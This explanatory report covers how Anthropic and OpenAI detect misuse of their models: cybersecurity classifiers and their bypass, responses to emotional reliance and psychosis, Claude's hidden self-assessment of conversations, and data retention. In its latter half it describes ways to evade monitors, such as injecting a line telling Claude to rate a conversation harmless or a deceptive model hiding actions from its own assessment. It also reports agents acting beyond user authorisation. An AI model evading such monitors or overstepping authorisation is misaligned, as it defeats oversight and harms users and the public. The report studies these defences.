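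A less disruptive emergency measure might have been to send every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready, as Anthropic had done with biology requests at launch. If the June filter already had the probe described in September, Anthropic could probably have made the change within a day. Rerouting would have failed if the bypass also hid the topic from the probe. It isn't known whether either side proposed this, and an order that barred all foreign users did not allow for it.

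Anthropic also keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, though it loses some goodwill with business customers by doing so. After Anthropic fixes a bypass, the data could help it find out whether anyone had used that bypass earlier.

### Changes up to November 2026

Reducing the false alarms took longer than blocking the bypass. In the meantime, Anthropic gave defenders other ways around the filter. From 21 August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model instructions directly, which removes the need to infer their intent.

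Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, 62 days after the redeployment. It lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need the latter because they often lack the source code. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so Anthropic was now permitting at least some of the work it had blocked in June. To do so, it had to change its policy, because a more accurate classifier alone wouldn't have been enough.

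In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 and resisted an automated attacker about as well. Anthropic also measured recall, which it had not done for the biology filter, and the classifier caught essentially every request in its harmful test set. Two outside firms sent more than 13,000 prompts between them without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic reported no critical jailbreak, but testers may have found one at the next severity level down.

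Cybersecurity interventions per session fell by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. In early tests it had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are equally robust (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If both reductions applied to the same users, about 16% of the earlier blocks would remain. Fable 5.2 still sends requests for penetration testing and exploits to Opus 4.8, so security professionals who need a stronger model for that work must apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

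## Finding harms that no classifier was looking for

Amazon's researchers could find the Fable 5 bypass within days because there was already a filter to test. A harm that no company has listed has no filter, and months can pass before anyone recognises it. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when some people became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT or had delusions that it encouraged. A year later, Anthropic described a method in which Claude reviews each conversation it has just had, partly to find misuse that no existing classifier covers.

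### From press reports to a safety test

By May 2025, the press was reporting on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports less unhealthy emotional reliance with GPT-5 than with the older GPT-4o, and over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. So by then the company had at least a rough way to measure the problem. It also listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short.

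OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) introduced the formal categories on 27 October. One category, emotional reliance, covers signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, obligations or well-being. Another covers mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis and mania. OpenAI added both to its standard safety tests for future models, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

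That was less than six months after the press reports of May, though the first cases must have occurred earlier. The company already had some awareness of the risk, since it had researched emotional reliance, but it did not routinely test for it before releases until October.

OpenAI fixed the problem mostly by changing the model rather than by adding a filter. Blocking someone who describes a delusion would leave that person without help, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer differently. In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him that no aircraft can do that, offers a way to calm down and suggests people he could talk to. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

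OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes later steps, including testing with simulated extended conversations and notifying a contact when a user may need support. By then, a court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in California.

### How common the problem is

In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated how often these conversations occur. The table shows the estimates and two measures of how much the updated GPT-5 improved. The automated score is the share of difficult test conversations in which the model responded as OpenAI wanted.

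| Category | Users in a given week | Messages | Automated score, previous and updated GPT-5 | Fewer poor responses than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Signs of suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

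Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added together.

These counts are uncertain. OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation and used them to search real traffic, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer cases. If the search wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. OpenAI doesn't report how many flags were wrong, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because many people with psychosis would use a popular chatbot anyway.

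The measured improvement depends on the test. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, poor responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%. Clinicians found a reduction of only 39%, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the first GPT-5. The two tests may have used different conversations. Another likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and track its performance, which would favour the automated test. The clinicians' ratings therefore seem the better evidence, although pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

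OpenAI estimates that poor responses in live traffic fell by 65% to 80%. City AM's *ChatGPT*, an article in a London business newspaper, calls the upgrade an "illusion of care" and points to the hundreds of millions of people who use the chatbot every week. That criticism seems too harsh given the clinicians' ratings, but OpenAI doesn't give the remaining failure rate, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still get a harmful answer.

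### Why checking single messages misses a slow harm

A user who writes "I like talking to you more than to my friends" might be joking, having a bad day or seriously dependent on the chatbot, and only the surrounding weeks of conversation show which. Delusions pose a further problem because the harm comes partly from the chatbot's answers. A user who mentions a strange aircraft hasn't broken any rule, and one politely interested reply does little damage, but fifty may convince the user that the aircraft is following them.

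A classifier can detect a weak signal much better if it combines many messages. Suppose it scores each message for emotional reliance, and messages from dependent users score on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than other people's. If the scores follow a normal distribution and differ by *d* standard deviations, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a single message, *d* is 0.3 and the AUC is 0.58, only slightly better than guessing. Averaging 100 independent messages from each user shrinks the random variation by a factor of ten. That raises *d* to 3 and the AUC to 0.98.

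The real gain would be smaller because one person's messages resemble each other. A novelist writing about a lonely man and his chatbot could send 100 misleading messages in a row. Some evidence also never appears in the chat, such as the fact that the user has stopped seeing friends.

User reports do little to reveal this harm, since a person who depends on the chatbot or believes its flattery has no reason to complain. Relatives may notice first, but they usually can't see the conversations. The company is best placed to find the pattern, if it keeps enough of the conversation history and decides to look.

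### Asking Claude about the conversation it has just had

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that the company's ordinary classifiers each look for specific kinds of violation. To find patterns outside those categories, the company had already used Clio, a tool that groups large numbers of conversations by topic, and a method that summarises conversations in several stages. Anthropic says these tools and its classifiers helped it find and ban an account behind influence campaigns for several clients.

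On 16 October 2026, Anthropic published a method that judges conversations one at a time but isn't tied to one kind of harm. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how the system adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's answers, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
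- what kind of harm it involves
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- the reason for the assessment, in one sentence

The written reason is especially useful for noticing new harms because it can describe something that has no category yet, while a weapons classifier can only produce a score for weapons. If hundreds of reasons mention the same unfamiliar scheme, staff have an early warning and a first draft of a policy.

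### Why the assessment is cheap

As a language model processes a conversation, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation before writing each new word. The conversation is still in the cache when Claude finishes an answer, so the system only has to process the extra instruction and the short assessment.

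Suppose a conversation is 20,000 tokens long, and the instruction and assessment together take 100. Self-assessment processes only those 100 tokens, while a separate classifier has to read all 20,000 and often a long policy as well. The saving in computing is somewhat less than a factor of 200, because each new token still has to be compared with everything in the cache.

Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing that Claude's answers require, according to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research. Some separate safety models add almost a quarter. An overhead of 2% makes it practical for a company to check every conversation, which matters when it doesn't know which ones to look at.

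Claude needs special training to do this well. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for matching them on points such as the type of harm and the priority. Because the rules are now partly built into Claude's training, a new rule may require more training, while a classifier like gpt-oss-safeguard would need only a new paragraph in its written policy. Staff can make some changes through the instruction itself, such as adding a note that a customer has permission to test a particular program for vulnerabilities.

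### What the 78% measures

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, which may well have been the same model that taught Claude to write the assessments. If the stronger classifier catches 80% of truly harmful conversations, self-assessment catches about 62% of them, plus any that the stronger classifier misses and it finds. When the stronger classifier is wrong, self-assessment is scored as correct if it makes the same mistake. 凤凰网 also lists this as a limit of the method, since Claude will tend to share its teacher's blind spots.

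A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high if people had to read every flag, because harmful conversations are rare. Anthropic avoids much of this reading by grouping flags by organisation every night and sending staff the accounts with several high-priority flags in one day.

If false flags occur independently, an innocent account that has 20 conversations in a day has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more. At a recall of 78%, an account with ten harmful conversations would get at least three flags more than 99.9% of the time. In practice false flags cluster, since a security teacher may trigger them all day. Counting flags per account should still reveal repeated misuse, but it won't catch someone who asks a single dangerous question.

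The misuse Anthropic says it has found since June fits this pattern. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations by a single business customer involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money. It also caught cases where Claude, working as an agent, did things its user hadn't authorised.

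Zhang and colleagues say that other methods had missed large-scale misuse of this kind. These cases are better evidence of usefulness than the 78% because they come from live traffic, and they show that self-assessment can fill gaps in coverage. They are weaker evidence that it can recognise a harm nobody has thought of, since neither child abuse nor fraud is new and Anthropic had rules against both.

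The closest thing to a test of whether a classifier can find harms it wasn't looking for is an experiment that removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Claude had read about fraud elsewhere, so the harm was new to the assessment training but not to the model. Emotional reliance would be a harder test because a lonely user makes no harmful request, so an instruction to look for harmful requests may produce no flag however long the conversation goes on.

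The method also works much better with larger models. Across four model sizes, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. This agrees with *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, which argues that more powerful models are better at detecting misuse. A company therefore can't rely on self-assessment for its smallest, cheapest models. Those models are less useful for difficult attacks, but they can still write scam messages well.

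### When the judge has been deceived

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the most obvious objection. If a prompt has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, Claude then has to judge the conversation with that prompt still in its context. A small separate classifier understands less, but the prompt that deceived Claude may not work on it.

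A jailbreak doesn't always stop a model from later classifying the request as harmful, though. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes a lack of "metacognitive coherence" in frontier models, meaning that a model may help with a request that it would classify as harmful if asked. Asking the model whether the request is harmful can catch such failures. This is less likely to work when the user has told a convincing lie, such as claiming to own the computer under attack.

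Anthropic's test suggests that determined attackers can often get past the assessment. When the team used it to block conversations in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to 凤凰网, this is because attackers can probe any filter whose blocks they can see. Anthropic therefore runs the assessment in the background, where users never see the result. But attackers now know the hidden question exists. They could include a sentence telling Claude to rate the conversation as harmless, though they would never learn whether it worked.

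A model that deceives people on its own initiative would be a more serious problem, because if Claude hid an unauthorised action in its answer, it could also hide it in its self-assessment. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with separate controls that the model can't get around by what it writes. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and has used its findings to improve the other classifiers.

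### Customers whose data Anthropic doesn't keep

Connecting messages over days or weeks requires storing something about them. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want zero data retention, under which the provider checks each prompt and answer and then discards them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company considers this insufficient for its strongest models because sophisticated misuse and the use of stolen passwords can spread over many sessions and accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each request in such an operation may look harmless by itself.

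This was why Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5. Anthropic says a log records every time a person opens the data, and the data is deleted after 30 days unless the company's systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Many customers in regulated industries still couldn't accept the rule. On 1 September, the company promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it had a replacement ready. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, opened as a public beta on 23 November. So for up to 12 weeks, Anthropic gave some of its largest customers an arrangement it had called inadequate for detecting the most sophisticated misuse.

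Under the new system, prompts and answers stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated monitoring checks a rolling window of this traffic for patterns. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

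This should work well against a thief with stolen credentials or an agent that exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop both. It would work badly if the customer were the offender. If the business with 100,000 child abuse violations had been using this system, it would have received the alerts itself. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which presumably excludes most such customers.

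Response speed now also depends on the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated firm has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank can probably do that around the clock, but a small law firm may not open a weekend alert until Monday.

The arrangement also makes it harder for Anthropic to learn about new harms. Its staff can't read the conversations, and the company doesn't use them to train classifiers. If a new kind of misuse first appears among these customers, Anthropic has to rely on their reports and write synthetic examples from them.

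OpenAI is testing a different compromise, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers. It also looks for patterns across related interactions without retaining the data, but it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI could learn directly from this signal that a known kind of misuse is spreading, but because the signal is defined in advance, it is much less useful for finding a harm that nobody has defined.
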